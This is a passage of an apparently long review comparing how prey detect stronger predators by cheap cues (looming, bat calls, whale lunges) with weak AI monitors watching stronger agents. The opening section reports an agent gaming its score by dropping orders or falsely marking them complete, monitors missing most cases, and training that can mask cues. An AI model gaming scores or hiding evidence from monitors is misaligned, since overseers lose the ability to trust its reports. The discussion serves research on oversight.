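# Can weaker monitors detect danger from stronger agents by cheap cues? Evidence from predators, prey and AI

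## Weak monitors, cheap cues and how detection is scored

Many animals escape predators that are larger, faster and better at learning than they are. They react to a simple event that comes shortly before an attack, such as a sound, a smell or a shape growing larger on the eye (looming), without having to work out what the predator is or what it will do next. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, because they often use a small, cheap model to watch a larger one and the small model cannot follow everything the large one does. In both cases a weak monitor, meaning a detector less capable than the agent it watches, has to rely on a simple cue. The question is when such a cue stays reliable and when the stronger agent starts to hide it. Biologists and AI researchers have worked on this separately, so a result about moths can suggest what to measure in an AI system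 but cannot replace the measurement.

### A moth and a bat, a small model and a larger one

Bats that hunt insects at night find them by calling and listening for the echoes. Each ear of a noctuid moth has only two auditory cells, one about 20 decibels less sensitive than the other, as *Adaptive auditory risk assessment in the dogbane tiger moth* describes. A bat calls faster as it closes in, and biologists think the moth judges the danger from the rate and loudness of the calls. Faint, infrequent calls from a distant bat generally produce a slight turn, while loud, frequent ones produce erratic flight, according to Nakano and Mason (2018), in *Early erratic flight response of the lucerne moth*. Some moths drop. Although this system is crude, evasive flight improves survival by 40 to 50% over earless species in the same places, according to *The anti-bat strategy of ultrasound absorption*.

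A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers give its size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can act as well as answer. It works in a loop in which the model chooses an action and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result.

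Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, gave an 8-billion-parameter agent the job of reconciling four orders with their delivery records. The agent saw a score, the share of orders in its report that it had marked complete. It could raise that score without doing the work by removing an unfinished order from the report or by marking an order complete without delivery evidence. It tried one of these exploits 14 times in 60 runs. A 3-billion-parameter monitor read the full log of actions and caught two of the 14. The monitor also flagged four of the 35 runs in which the agent had only made mistakes.

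The weak monitor did poorly, even though the gap in ability was small compared with that between a moth and a bat. Two fixed rules, one per exploit, did far better on the same runs, catching all 14 and flagging one honest failure. The comparison favors the rules because they follow the same definitions that Kezendirane used to label the runs. Still, a few lines of code could find traces of the harmful act in the log that a 3-billion-parameter model mostly missed.

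### Proximal cues, signals and indices

A proximal cue is a simple, observable sign close to the harmful act. A monitor can detect it without modeling the agent's aims, as in the two-rule check. Inferring intent, by contrast, requires working out what the agent is trying to do.

How well a cue works depends heavily on how directly it reflects what the agent did. Kezendirane scripted three runs that all ended with a perfect visible score and only half of the orders correctly reconciled. In one, the agent had recorded every order but made errors; in another it had marked three untouched orders complete; in the third it had dropped three orders from the report. The gap between score and real progress, a seemingly obvious warning sign, was the same in all three, so only the agent's actions could separate cheating from error. Kezendirane notes that even a label based on behaviour cannot distinguish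 a deliberate shortcut from confusion. That distinction doesn't matter to a moth, but it may matter a good deal to a developer, because a confused model and a deceptive one need different repairs.

Fixed cues can also miss exploits that nobody has listed. Kezendirane scripted one in which the agent pads its report with orders outside the task and completes them, raising the share of orders completed. A more capable monitor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, usually described the padding correctly but flagged none of 25 cases. An 8-billion-parameter monitor flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest look-alikes. But its explanations were wrong every time, describing actions that had not occurred, and when Kezendirane added a structured summary of the changes to the log, it also flagged 15 of the look-alikes. Kezendirane declines to count the catches as recognition, which seems right. Because added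 information so easily caused false alarms, the result seems to be weak evidence that a monitor can work like a moth's ear, giving the right alarm without understanding.

Biologists separate cues from signals by asking why a trait exists. *Animal Signals* (Maynard-Smith and Harper, 2003) defines a signal as an act or structure that evolved because of its effect on other animals, whose response also evolved. A cue is anything an animal can use as a guide to action, whether or not it evolved to inform anyone. The bat's call is therefore a cue for the moth, since the bat calls to find food. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (Turner, Spike and Magrath, 2023) notes that detection theory uses "signal" more broadly, for any evidence of an event.

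An index is a cue that physics, metabolism or computation ties to the thing it reveals, so that faking or hiding it is costly. Maynard-Smith and Harper use the word more strictly, for a signal that an animal lacking the relevant quality cannot produce. Biologists still debate whether signals are honest because they cannot be faked or because faking them is too costly, and Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry's *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* presents these as rival explanations. The looser sense suits a comparison with AI, where cues are rarely impossible to fake.

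How much an animal loses by faking a signal can vary. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) models a trait, such as a bird's tail length, whose best value for everyday purposes rises with the animal's quality. If that value rises steeply, a poor-quality animal that copies a good one must have a tail far from its own best length and loses a lot, whereas if it rises gently, the copier loses little. The model concerns courtship, but it is also worth asking of any cue for danger how much of its success the agent would give up by hiding the cue.

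### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A monitor's hit rate is the share of dangerous cases in which it raises the alarm. This is also called recall or the true positive rate in AI papers. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it raises the alarm. Some tests, including *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), report the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous cases in which the monitor raises no alarm, or one minus the hit rate.

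Cues vary in strength, and harmless events sometimes produce strong ones, so the monitor needs a threshold above which it raises the alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Turner and colleagues stress that moving the threshold can only exchange one kind of error for the other, and that both fall together only when the monitor gets better at telling danger from noise.

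Kezendirane's monitors are an example of this trade-off. Each monitor judged the same runs under two prompts. With the "checklist" prompt, it had to report events that matched the two exploits named in the prompt, and nothing else counted. With the "effect" prompt, it had to decide whether any action had raised the score without real progress.

| Monitor | Exploits caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
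|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, checklist | 2 | 4 |
| 3 billion parameters, effect | 0 | 0 |
| 8 billion parameters, checklist | 13 | 20 |
| 8 billion parameters, effect | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, checklist | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, effect | 9 | 1 |
| Two-rule check | 14 | 1 |

With the first prompt, the 8-billion-parameter monitor caught nearly all the exploits but also flagged more than half of the honest failures. After the prompt was reworded, it flagged no honest failures but missed ten exploits. Gemini separated exploits from honest failures better under either wording. But Gemini was also much better at the task, completing nine of ten clean runs against the agent's two, so it was a strong monitor watching a weak agent. With only 14 exploits, none of these rates is precise.

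### When an alarm is worth raising

Where should the threshold sit? Let *p* be the chance of danger before the monitor observes anything, and let *x* be what it then observes. Staying quiet risks a miss, so its expected cost is the chance of danger given *x*, times the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm risks a false one, so its expected cost is the chance of safety given *x*, times the cost of a false alarm. The alarm is the better choice when the first product is larger. Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an observation into the chance of its cause, then gives the condition:

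$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{danger})}{P(x \mid \text{safety})} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the observation is under danger than under safety. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) gives the same rule for a foraging animal. The loss from a false alarm is what the animal gives up by fleeing when no predator is near, and the loss from a miss is what it suffers by feeding when one is.

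Suppose that danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases and that a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold for the likelihood ratio is then 999 × 1/10,000, or about 0.1. An observation nine times likelier under safety than under danger still justifies the alarm, because it lowers the chance of danger only to about 1 in 9,000, and an alarm is justified above about 1 in 10,000. With no observation the ratio is 1, so this monitor should sound the alarm by default and stay silent only when it has good evidence of safety.

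Randolph Nesse, a physician who works on evolutionary medicine, uses the term "smoke detector principle" for the general point that a well-adjusted defence produces many false alarms when responding does little harm and missing a danger is ruinous. In Nesse, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, an impala hears a noise behind a bush. Fleeing uses 300 kilocalories and an attack is counted as a loss of 300,000, so the impala should run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 in 1,000. Of 1,000 flights at that threshold, 999 are unnecessary, though the proportion would be lower for louder noises, well above the threshold. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, adds that better information can reduce the false alarms without reducing safety.

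The rule's weakness is that it treats each decision as the only one. Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, state the standard expectation that prey should react more readily where predators are common. Trimmer and colleagues found that the opposite can be true. Their model animal uses one unit of reserves at each step, gains two if it feeds, and must build up its reserves before it can breed. It dies if it runs out, or if it feeds while a predator is present. When the chance of a predator rose from 0.05 to 0.2 at every step, the best policy was to demand stronger evidence before fleeing, because hiding only postponed feeding to an equally dangerous moment and the animal could not hide forever. The standard expectation holds when danger comes in short spells that the animal can wait out.

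People who must review a monitor's alarms every day are in a similar position to the animal, with their hours corresponding to its reserves. None of these studies modelled a review team, so the direction of the effect for reviewers is a guess.

### The price of rare danger

If a monitor with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate checks 100,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous, it catches 95 of the dangerous ones. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless cases, which makes 999 false alarms. About 9% of its 1,094 alarms are correct.

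If a miss really is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, this monitor should raise the alarm even more often. Assume that the strength of the cue follows two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless cases and one for dangerous cases. Turner and colleagues' formula for the best threshold then gives a false alarm rate of about 8% and a hit rate of 99.5%. False alarms rise from 999 to about 8,000 per batch, while misses fall from five per batch to about one in every two batches. The total harm from errors falls by roughly three quarters, but the share of alarms that are correct drops to little more than 1%.

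A large share of wild animals' alarms are false. The Conversation's *Why prey animals often see threats where there are none* reports that over half of the anti-predator responses in greylag goose flocks happen with no predator nearby, as do more than three quarters of those in willow tits and semipalmated sandpipers. (These figures, like the 91% above, are shares of alarms, not false alarm rates.) A goose loses an average of 19 minutes of feeding each time. As the rule predicts, sandpipers raise fewer false alarms late in their stopover, when they have fattened for migration and taking off takes more energy.

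A score that ignores how rare danger is can hide how many alarms are false. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use g-mean², which in its simpler form multiplies the hit rate by the share of harmless cases left unflagged. On that form, the monitor with 9% correct alarms would score 0.94 out of 1. Test sets in which misbehaviour is common can hide false alarms too. Exploits made up almost a quarter of Kezendirane's runs. If they made up one run in 1,000, only about one in 600 alarms from the 8-billion-parameter monitor with the checklist prompt would be correct.

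### What would count for and against cheap cues

So far we have treated the agent as fixed. Natural selection changes predators over generations, because individuals whose inherited traits bring them more prey tend to leave more offspring. A trait that weakens the cue prey rely on can spread without any predator knowing that the cue exists. AI training changes a single model directly. Training software scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts its parameters to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends, even indirectly, on the cue a monitor watches, these adjustments can weaken the cue.

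Either process can produce masking, which is any change in an agent that makes a cue less informative to the monitor, even if the change arose for another reason. High hit rates on an agent that has never had a reason to hide are therefore weak evidence that the monitor would detect one that has. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) found that the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, was easy to follow in several leading models. They present their measure as a complement to tests against deliberately evasive models.

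Better evidence for relying on a cheap cue would be a hit rate that holds, at the same false alarm rate, after selection or training has favoured agents that escape notice. The best evidence would show that agents that suppress the cue also fail at the harmful act, as a bat that hunts by echolocation would fail to catch prey if it stopped calling. Evidence against relying on the cue would be a hit rate that falls under such pressure while agents keep succeeding at the harmful act, or a monitor that catches only the exploits its designers had already described. A monitor can also fail when no agent masks the cue, if it maintains its hit rate only by raising more alarms than people can answer.

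## Flies, crabs and fish that flee an expanding image

When an object comes straight towards an eye, its image grows, slowly at first and then very fast just before contact. Many animals run, jump or hide when they see this, whatever the object is. In *Hermit crab response to a visual threat is sensitive to looming cues*, Shragai, Ping and colleagues (2017) showed Caribbean hermit crabs a geometric star on a computer screen. The crabs hid when the star expanded, but not when it shrank or stayed still at full size. The faster it expanded, the sooner they hid. A star has little in common with a hermit crab's predators except its growing image, so the growth seems to be enough to make the crabs hide.

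Young crayfish also escape predators that they show no sign of recognising. *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* (Herberholz and Marquart, 2012) describes an experiment in which dragonfly nymphs attacked them. The crayfish showed no vigilance, but they dodged half of the strikes with a fast flip of the tail. When caught, they broke free more than three quarters of the time, so fewer than one attack in eight succeeded. Touch and moving water can trigger the tail-flip as well as sight, so looming can't explain all of these escapes.

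### Why the image grows

Let *r* be half the object's width, *D* its distance from the eye and *v* its speed. The line of sight and half of the object form two sides of a right-angled triangle, so the angle that the whole object fills on the eye is

$$\theta = 2\arctan\left(\frac{r}{D}\right)$$

As the object approaches, *D* shrinks at the rate *v*. Differentiating the angle with respect to time gives its growth rate:

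$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{2rv}{D^2 + r^2}$$

At long range, *D*² dominates the denominator, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the growth rate. The image of a 10 cm wide object approaching at 1 m/s grows by 1.4° per second at a distance of 2 m and by 135° per second at 20 cm.

Looming is therefore an index, as defined earlier, because an attacker on a straight course cannot reach its prey without its image growing in the prey's eye. The attacker can still change how late the growth becomes noticeable.

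Suppose the prey flees when the image grows by 1 radian (about 57°) per second. Setting the growth rate to 1 and solving for *D* gives the distance at which the prey flees, √(2*rv* − *r*²) metres. Dividing that distance by *v* gives the time left before contact.

| Attacker | Half-width | Speed | Distance at alarm | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide and fast | 5 cm | 1 m/s | 31 cm | 0.31 s |
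| Wide and slow | 5 cm | 0.25 m/s | 15 cm | 0.60 s |
| Narrow and fast | 1.25 cm | 1 m/s | 16 cm | 0.16 s |

Cutting an attacker's speed to a quarter halves the distance at which the prey reacts, but the attacker takes four times as long to cover each centimetre, so the prey has about twice as much time to escape. Cutting the attacker's width to a quarter also halves the distance, but the attacker still approaches at full speed, so the prey has half as much time. A slow approach can still help if the attacker finishes with a lunge. An attacker that crept to 15 cm and then lunged at 1 m/s would arrive 0.15 s after the prey reacts, about as soon as the narrow attacker.

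The growth rate can never exceed 2*v*/*r*, so an attacker with a half-width of 5 cm never sets off this alarm if it moves slower than 2.5 cm/s. An alarm based on size, such as one that made the prey flee whenever an image filled 20°, would detect this wide attacker at 28 cm, whatever its speed. It would not detect the narrow one until 7 cm, so a narrow profile helps an attacker against either kind of alarm.

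Being narrow does not help an attacker if the animal watching it divides the image's angle by its growth rate. For a distant object of any width, the result, called *tau*, is close to *D*/*v*, the time left before contact. *Tau* is only as accurate as the two measurements behind it, and *Unifying Time to Contact Estimation and Collision Avoidance across Species* adds the condition that both be free of noise. Some animals seem to use something like *tau*. According to *Seeing what is coming* (1999), certain neurons in pigeons signal the time remaining before a collision, while locusts rely on a simpler strategy.

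### The locust's collision detector

Each side of a locust's brain has a large neuron, the lobula giant movement detector (LGMD), that gathers signals from one eye's entire field of view. It receives about 15,000 excitatory inputs, each from a small patch of the view, and about 500 inhibitory ones (Qin, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *A Bio-Inspired Research Paradigm of Collision Perception Neurons Enabling Neuro-Robotic Integration*). Every spike, or brief electrical pulse, in the LGMD triggers one in a second neuron, whose thick fibre runs to the nerve centres that control jumping and flight.

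Gabbiani, Krapp and Laurent (1999), in *Computation of Object Approach by a Wide-Field, Motion-Sensitive Neuron*, recorded from that second neuron in 34 locusts while dark squares expanded on a screen. The squares imitated objects 12 to 28 cm wide approaching at 2 to 10 m/s. The firing rate climbed, peaked and then fell. In each locust, the peak came a fixed time after the image reached a fixed angular size, regardless of the object's size or speed. Across locusts, the angle ranged from 15° to 40° and the delay from 15 to 35 milliseconds. In one cell, for example, the peak came 27 milliseconds after the image reached 24°. Large changes in brightness, contrast and body temperature made little difference, and *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* reports that shape and texture do not matter either.

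The firing rate follows a product of two terms, a formula that goes back to *Elementary computation of object approach by wide-field visual neuron*:

$$\theta'(t-\delta)\; e^{-\alpha\,\theta(t-\delta)}$$

Here θ′ is the growth rate, δ is the delay and α is a constant that differs between animals. Faster growth increases firing, while the exponential term represents inhibition that strengthens as the image gets larger. Firing rises early in an approach, then falls as inhibition outweighs the effect of growth.

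The formula also explains why the switch comes at a fixed angle. The growth rate can be written as (2*v*/*r*) sin²(θ/2), which rises at a proportional rate of θ′ cot(θ/2). The exponential term shrinks at a proportional rate of αθ′. The product peaks when these two rates are equal. Both contain θ′, so it cancels, which removes the object's size and speed and leaves cot(θ/2) = α. For the cell with a threshold of 24°, α is about 4.7.

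So the peak works as a size alarm and has the same weakness against narrow attackers. Gabbiani and colleagues point out that the growth of an image over time depends only on the ratio of *r* to *v*, so the narrow attacker in the table, at 1 m/s, produces the same image at every moment as the wide one would at 4 m/s. Both would reach 24° about 59 milliseconds before contact. After the 27-millisecond delay, the locust would have 32 milliseconds left, compared with 208 for the wide attacker at 1 m/s. The peak comes too late to be useful for even smaller or faster objects, such as Qin and colleagues' example of an object 8 cm wide that approaches at 8 m/s.

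Researchers still disagree about how the neuron produces this response. A rival model, in which excitation races against inhibition through several layers of cells, predicts that the response always peaks before the object reaches its full size. Qin and colleagues note that the formula describes the neuron well only when the object approaches at constant speed, which is a limitation because predators often accelerate.

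### Size and speed in the fruit fly

To detect a growing image, a fly has to ignore the scene sweeping across its eyes whenever it turns and the darkening caused by passing shadows. *Ultra-selective looming detection from radial motion opponency* (2017) reports that the shape of one type of fruit fly neuron, LPLC2, filters most of this out. The cells that feed it each respond to motion in one of four directions: up, down, forwards or backwards. An LPLC2 cell has a separate set of branches for each direction, and each set spreads out from the cell's centre in that direction. An image expanding from the centre of the cell's view therefore excites all four sets at once. Inward motion excites other cells that inhibit LPLC2.

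The LPLC2 cells respond as their wiring would suggest. In eight flies, they responded to dark expanding discs at every speed tested, but not to shrinking dark discs, the same amount of darkening without motion, or motion of the whole scene. Outward motion along two arms of a cross produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to each arm alone, so the cells favour expansion over a single moving edge.

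LPLC2 and another type of cell, LC4, both pass signals to the giant fibre, a very thick neuron that runs from the fly's brain to the nerve centres for its legs and wings. Together they supply 98.5% of the direct connections that the giant fibre receives from the fly's visual centres, according to *The Drosophila escape motor circuit shows differential vulnerability to aging*. LPLC2 carries the size of the image and LC4 carries its speed of growth. The giant fibre adds the two, whereas the locust formula multiplies them. A fast attacker with a smaller image can therefore set it off, and so can a slow one with a large image, which an alarm based on speed alone might miss.

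One spike in the giant fibre is normally enough to launch a jump. Chai, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter-duration escapes driven by Drosophila giant interneurons promote survival during predation*, tested whether that spike keeps flies alive. They put 100 flies with silenced giant fibres in a chamber with 100 normal flies and ten wild-caught damselflies, and counted the survivors after eight hours. Over repeated trials, the damselflies ate more of the silenced flies than of the normal ones. In filmed attacks, the silenced flies escaped about half as often as normal ones, though the films covered only 31 attacks.

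The silenced flies reacted no later than normal flies, but they used a slower take-off that lasts more than 7 milliseconds. The giant fibre triggers a shorter, less stable take-off, and earlier work estimated that it does so when the image spans about 40°. Normal flies escaped every filmed attack in which the damselfly's speed peaked below 0.167 m/s. The damselflies that caught normal flies sped up as they approached, whereas those that failed kept a nearly constant speed. With so few attacks this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a late burst of speed leaves too little time between the alarm and contact.

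### A crab that adjusts its run

A fly's take-off takes milliseconds, but a crab running for cover has time to change its speed. Oliva and Tomsic (2016), in *Object approach computation by a giant neuron*, studied the South American crab *Neohelice granulata* on a floating styrofoam ball that turned as the crab ran. Screens showed seven simulated approaches by dark squares, each starting 5 m away. The squares' half-widths ranged from 8.5 to 64 cm and their speeds from 35.5 to 286 cm/s, all faster than the crab's top speed of 35 cm/s.

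The crab starts to run when the image has grown by 7° since the approach began, however fast it grows. A square with a half-width of 17 cm reaches that point about 1.8 m away, which leaves the crab 5 seconds before contact at the slowest speed tested and 0.6 seconds at the fastest. The time left also depends on the square's width. At 142.5 cm/s, the widest square would set off the run about 2.4 seconds before contact and the narrowest about 0.8 seconds before.

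Once the crab is running, its speed depends on how far the image has grown past the threshold and how fast it is still growing:

$$u = (\Delta\theta - 7^\circ)\,\theta', \qquad \text{running speed} = v_{\max}\,\frac{u}{u_{50} + u}$$

Δθ is the growth since the approach began, *v*max is about 24 cm/s, and *u*50 is the value of *u* at which the crab runs at half that speed. If the image stops growing, the crab slows down at once, which saves energy when a threat turns out to be harmless.

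A giant neuron called MLG2 may supply the crab with θ′, the image's growth rate. Oliva and Tomsic recorded from it in 12 crabs and compared its firing rate with three properties of the image. Growth rate fitted best, with an error of 2.1 spikes per second, against 3.4 for acceleration and 8.9 for size. When they replaced the growth rate in the equation with the neuron's firing rate, the result matched the crabs' running speeds with a correlation of 0.98. They had fitted the equation's constants to the same seven approaches, so the match shows that the neuron carries the right information but doesn't show that the crab uses it. To settle that, someone would have to silence the neuron, as Chai and colleagues did with the fly's giant fibre.

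Crabs also miss some attacks. In *Behavioural and neural responses of crabs show evidence for selective attention*, they responded to simulated predators 75.4% of the time on average, and they responded later to a single predator when it stood out less from its background. Low contrast is thus another way to shorten the prey's warning without changing the predator's width or speed.

### How much warning a zebrafish gets

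An accurate alarm can still come too late. In *The Strategy of Predator Evasion in Response to a Visual Looming Stimulus*, McKee and McHenry (2020) measured the visual angle an approaching image reaches when adult zebrafish flee, then worked out which predators the fish would escape by fleeing at that angle.

The threshold angle is hard to measure because a fish decides to flee before a camera shows it moving, and the image keeps growing in between. If researchers assume too short a delay, they get too large a threshold. McKee and McHenry projected an expanding circle onto the side of a tank for 56 zebrafish and filmed the fish at 1,000 frames per second. They then tested 100 possible thresholds, checking for each one whether the fish always fled the same length of time after the image passed it. The best fits were thresholds between 10.3° and 15.8°, with delays of 740 to 780 milliseconds.

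Those fits are based on only 12 to 17 responses and account for about half of the variation in response times. The delay is also surprisingly long. Earlier studies assumed delays of 35 milliseconds for goldfish, with a threshold of about 21°, and 35 or 81 milliseconds for zebrafish larvae, with thresholds of about 22° and 72°. McKee and McHenry suggest that differences in method, including the assumed delay, may explain the disagreement.

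They also put zebrafish one at a time into a large tank with a live predator, a Texas cichlid 15 cm long, and filmed two escapes from each of 48 fish. To estimate the visual angle that triggered each escape, they counted back from the escape by the delay found in the first experiment. The middle half of these angles lay between 6.3° and 17.4°, which fits the results with projected images. Because the estimate relies on the first experiment's delay, it checks that the two experiments agree but does not measure the angle independently. The cichlid never caught a fish, so the test could not show when the alarm fails.

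In a model of the attack, a predator 2.5 cm wide swims at constant speed towards the place where the prey was. The prey flees at 3.7 cm/s, the average speed measured with the live cichlid, and a gap of less than 2 cm probably means capture. With a threshold of about 14°, the prey escapes if the predator is slower or only slightly faster. If the predator approaches at more than about twice the prey's escape speed, the prey probably fails to escape, whichever way it turns.

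The limit is easy to reproduce. A predator 2.5 cm wide spans 14° of the prey's view at a distance of 10.2 cm. At 7.4 cm/s, twice the prey's speed, it covers more than half that distance (5.9 cm) during the prey's 0.8-second delay, leaving a gap of 4.3 cm when the prey starts to move. Even if the prey flees in the best direction, the predator closes to half that gap, about 2.1 cm. With the goldfish figures of 21° and 35 milliseconds, the same calculation gives a limit of about three times the prey's speed, so the factor of two should not be taken as a general rule for fish.

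Many fish that feed by suction stay on the side of this limit that is safe for the prey, because they brake as they close in, perhaps to aim better. A predator's narrowness is a greater danger to the prey than its speed. In the model, a much narrower predator would catch the prey at almost any speed, as the geometry suggests. Some whales, fish and cuttlefish reduce the warning their approach gives.

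### False alarms and when to flee

Harmless things, such as passing insects and falling leaves, loom too. An animal can reduce false alarms by reacting only to a certain range of sizes and speeds. In *A simple threat-detection strategy in mice*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed mice a dark disc that expanded overhead. The mice were most likely to run for shelter when the disc grew from 10° to 40° at 57 to 320° per second. Slower growth tended to make them freeze, and growth above about 450° per second made them rear up and look.

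Yang and colleagues then showed the mice simulations of real objects. The mice ran for shelter from an approaching kite or owl, but not from a fly or a dragonfly, because the insect's image spent almost no time in the critical range. This filter can also miss dangers. The mice did not run from a simulated apple falling from a tree, although it could hurt them. They might also fail to flee from an attacker whose image grew too fast for the range.

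Animals also habituate, meaning they stop fleeing from a threatening image if no harm ever follows it. Evans and colleagues describe how quickly this happens. Each harmless approach lowers the estimated chance of danger, so it makes sense for the animal to require stronger evidence before it flees again. Habituation is often specific to one stimulus or place, which should limit how much it lowers the hit rate when a different threat appears.

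Habituation is strong enough to interfere with experiments. Gabbiani and colleagues left 40 seconds between approaches and still saw clear habituation in two of 15 neurons, while McKee and McHenry waited an hour after each response. Repetition can also have the opposite effect, as in the experiments with simulated predators, where crabs became slightly more likely to run as the series went on.

A prey animal may do better to stay for a while even when it is sure it has seen a predator. The biologists Ronald Ydenberg and Lawrence Dill objected to earlier work that treated the moment of flight as the moment of detection. In their economic model, the expected loss from staying rises as the predator gets closer, and the animal should flee when that loss equals the loss from leaving. As an invented example, suppose that the expected loss from staying is 600/*D* units when the predator is *D* metres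 away. An animal that would lose 20 units of food by leaving should flee at 30 m, while one that would lose 40 units should wait until 15 m.

Unlike this model, a fixed threshold angle predicts that flight distance depends on the predator's width and not on what the prey would lose. The evidence that Evans and colleagues review favours a threshold that varies. Unfed crayfish make fewer tail-flips when something sweeps overhead. In hungry zebrafish larvae, serotonin-releasing neurons become more active and recruit visual cells tuned to small objects. Researchers have suggested that this makes the larvae more likely to approach a small image as food rather than flee from it.

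## Whales, fish and cuttlefish that hide their approach

A predator attacking underwater looms in the prey's view and pushes water ahead of it. Some predators keep these cues too weak to alarm the prey until the attack is almost over. Some bats do the same with sound by calling quietly. Other predators cancel the cue with an opposite one, or cover it with a stronger one that the prey ignores. All of these methods count as masking. But if a trait hides the predator only as a by-product, natural selection has not yet favored hiding the cue, and a cue that has been reliable so far may fail once it does.

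### Humpback whales that open their mouths late

Anchovies should be able to escape humpback whales, because large animals swim faster than small ones but turn in much wider circles. By a standard rule of pursuit, a predator can make up for its wide turns only if the ratio of its speed to the prey's exceeds the square root of the ratio of their turning radii. A humpback's turning radius is about 100 times an anchovy's, so the whale would have to be more than about ten times as fast. But when humpbacks opened their mouths to feed, they were only about 60% faster than the fleeing anchovies (Cade, Carey and colleagues, 2019, *Predator-informed looming stimulus experiments*).

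Cade and colleagues tested what makes anchovies flee by filming them with high-speed cameras while a disc expanded on a screen as if approaching at constant speed. They allowed 61 milliseconds for the fish's reaction time, which they estimated from separate tests with a bright flash. On average, the threshold for fleeing was reached when the disc's apparent size was growing by 1.66 radians (95°) per second, and thresholds for individual fish ranged from 0.89 to 2.06 radians per second.

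Cade and colleagues then simulated attacks by a humpback 10.5 m long, using speeds and mouth movements recorded by suction-cup tags on wild whales. The widest part of such a whale is more than 4 m behind its snout, so its image grows slowly while its mouth is closed. If the whale is 2 m across at its widest and swims at 4 m/s, the looming formula implies that its widest part would reach the anchovies' average threshold about 2 m from the eye, after the snout had passed the fish. The narrower head is closer and gives some warning, but they calculate that a whale with its mouth shut could still come within 1 m of a school before the fish reacted.

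When the whale opens its mouth, its jaws soon look wider than the body behind them. The widest part of the image is suddenly metres closer to the fish, and it is expanding as well as approaching. In the simulation, the image's growth rate passed through the anchovies' whole range of thresholds within one frame of the animation (less than 17 milliseconds). The anchovies fled 30 to 270 milliseconds after the jaws became the widest part.

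Wild schools behaved similarly. In 67 of 80 attacks that the tags filmed, the school scattered around the time the whale opened its mouth, on average 300 milliseconds afterwards. The timing varied a lot, and one school scattered 400 milliseconds before the mouth opened, so the whales do not always go unnoticed.

In a model of the attack, a humpback that waits until it reaches the edge of a school to open its mouth can catch 30 to 60% of the fish. If it opens its mouth one second earlier, every fish escapes. During a fast attack, opening a quarter of a second too early gives the whale 36% less net energy for each unit it uses.

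The whale also has to use extra energy to get the timing right. A lunge takes the least energy when the whale opens its mouth at top speed and lets the incoming water slow its body down. Whales do this when they eat krill, small crustaceans that do not flee from them. Humpbacks hunting anchovies varied their timing much more. In fast attacks they opened their mouths an average of 2 seconds after reaching top speed, so they had sped up more than they needed to. In slow attacks they opened their mouths about a second before top speed and had to accelerate tons of water along with their own bodies. Finding and chasing schools also takes time, and whales hunting anchovies lunged about 4 times an hour, compared with 23 for whales eating krill. Cade and colleagues estimate that a lunge that catches 40% of a school yields 6.8 times as much energy as a lunge at krill, so the two diets provide roughly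 the same energy per hour.

It is less clear whether humpbacks also swim slowly in order to hide. In the fast attacks they reached about 4.5 m/s, although researchers have recorded 8.2 m/s from a larger humpback. Domenici, Spina and Jourdain (2026), in *Locomotion and hunting strategies of large vertebrate predators in pelagic waters*, interpret the lower speed as stealth, because a faster attacker looms sooner. Their article is an opinion paper and takes the whales' speed from Cade and colleagues, whose own model points the other way. In that model the mouth sets off the alarm at almost any speed, so a faster whale catches more fish, provided that it times the opening precisely. The timing becomes harder as speed rises, and doubling the speed of a slow attack takes 68% more energy. Humpbacks may therefore hold back to save energy or to leave more room for error. (Paolo Domenici is an author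 of both papers, so the disagreement is one of emphasis more than of camps.)

Most of the masking is probably a by-product. Lunge feeding evolved within the last 5 million years, and Cade and colleagues think it arose as a way of eating krill, which whales don't need to deceive. Their playbacks support this, because simulated attacks based on krill-feeding whales hid the approach as well as those based on anchovy-feeding whales. Average reactions came 120 and 140 milliseconds, respectively, after the jaws became the widest part of the image. The careful timing, however, wastes energy unless the prey can flee, so it looks like an adjustment to fish. The study doesn't show whether whales inherit it or learn it.

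The anchovies could escape the whales by becoming more sensitive. In the model, 97% of the school would escape if their threshold fell from 1.66 to 0.5 radians per second, and nearly all would at 0.3. But an anchovy that bolts early leaves the school and becomes an easier target for the many predators that take one fish at a time. The present threshold works well enough against those predators. A sea lion, for example, triggers an escape from about half a metre away, which gives the anchovy time to move 6.6 cm, more than the width of the sea lion's jaw.

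Cade and colleagues suggest that humpbacks benefit from being rare, because more common predators have had the most influence on the anchovy's escape threshold. This explanation is plausible but after the fact. A test would have to compare anchovies from places with many humpbacks to those from places with few.

The trick also depends on the size of the whale. A blue whale's mouth opens so slowly that it alarms the fish 1.2 seconds before it is fully open. In the model, a blue whale catches less than 15% of the fish, which may be why blue whales eat almost nothing but krill. Humpbacks also benefit from their flippers, which are 3 to 4 m long and white underneath. They sometimes turn the white side towards fleeing fish and scare them back towards the mouth.

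### Narrow heads in front of wide bodies

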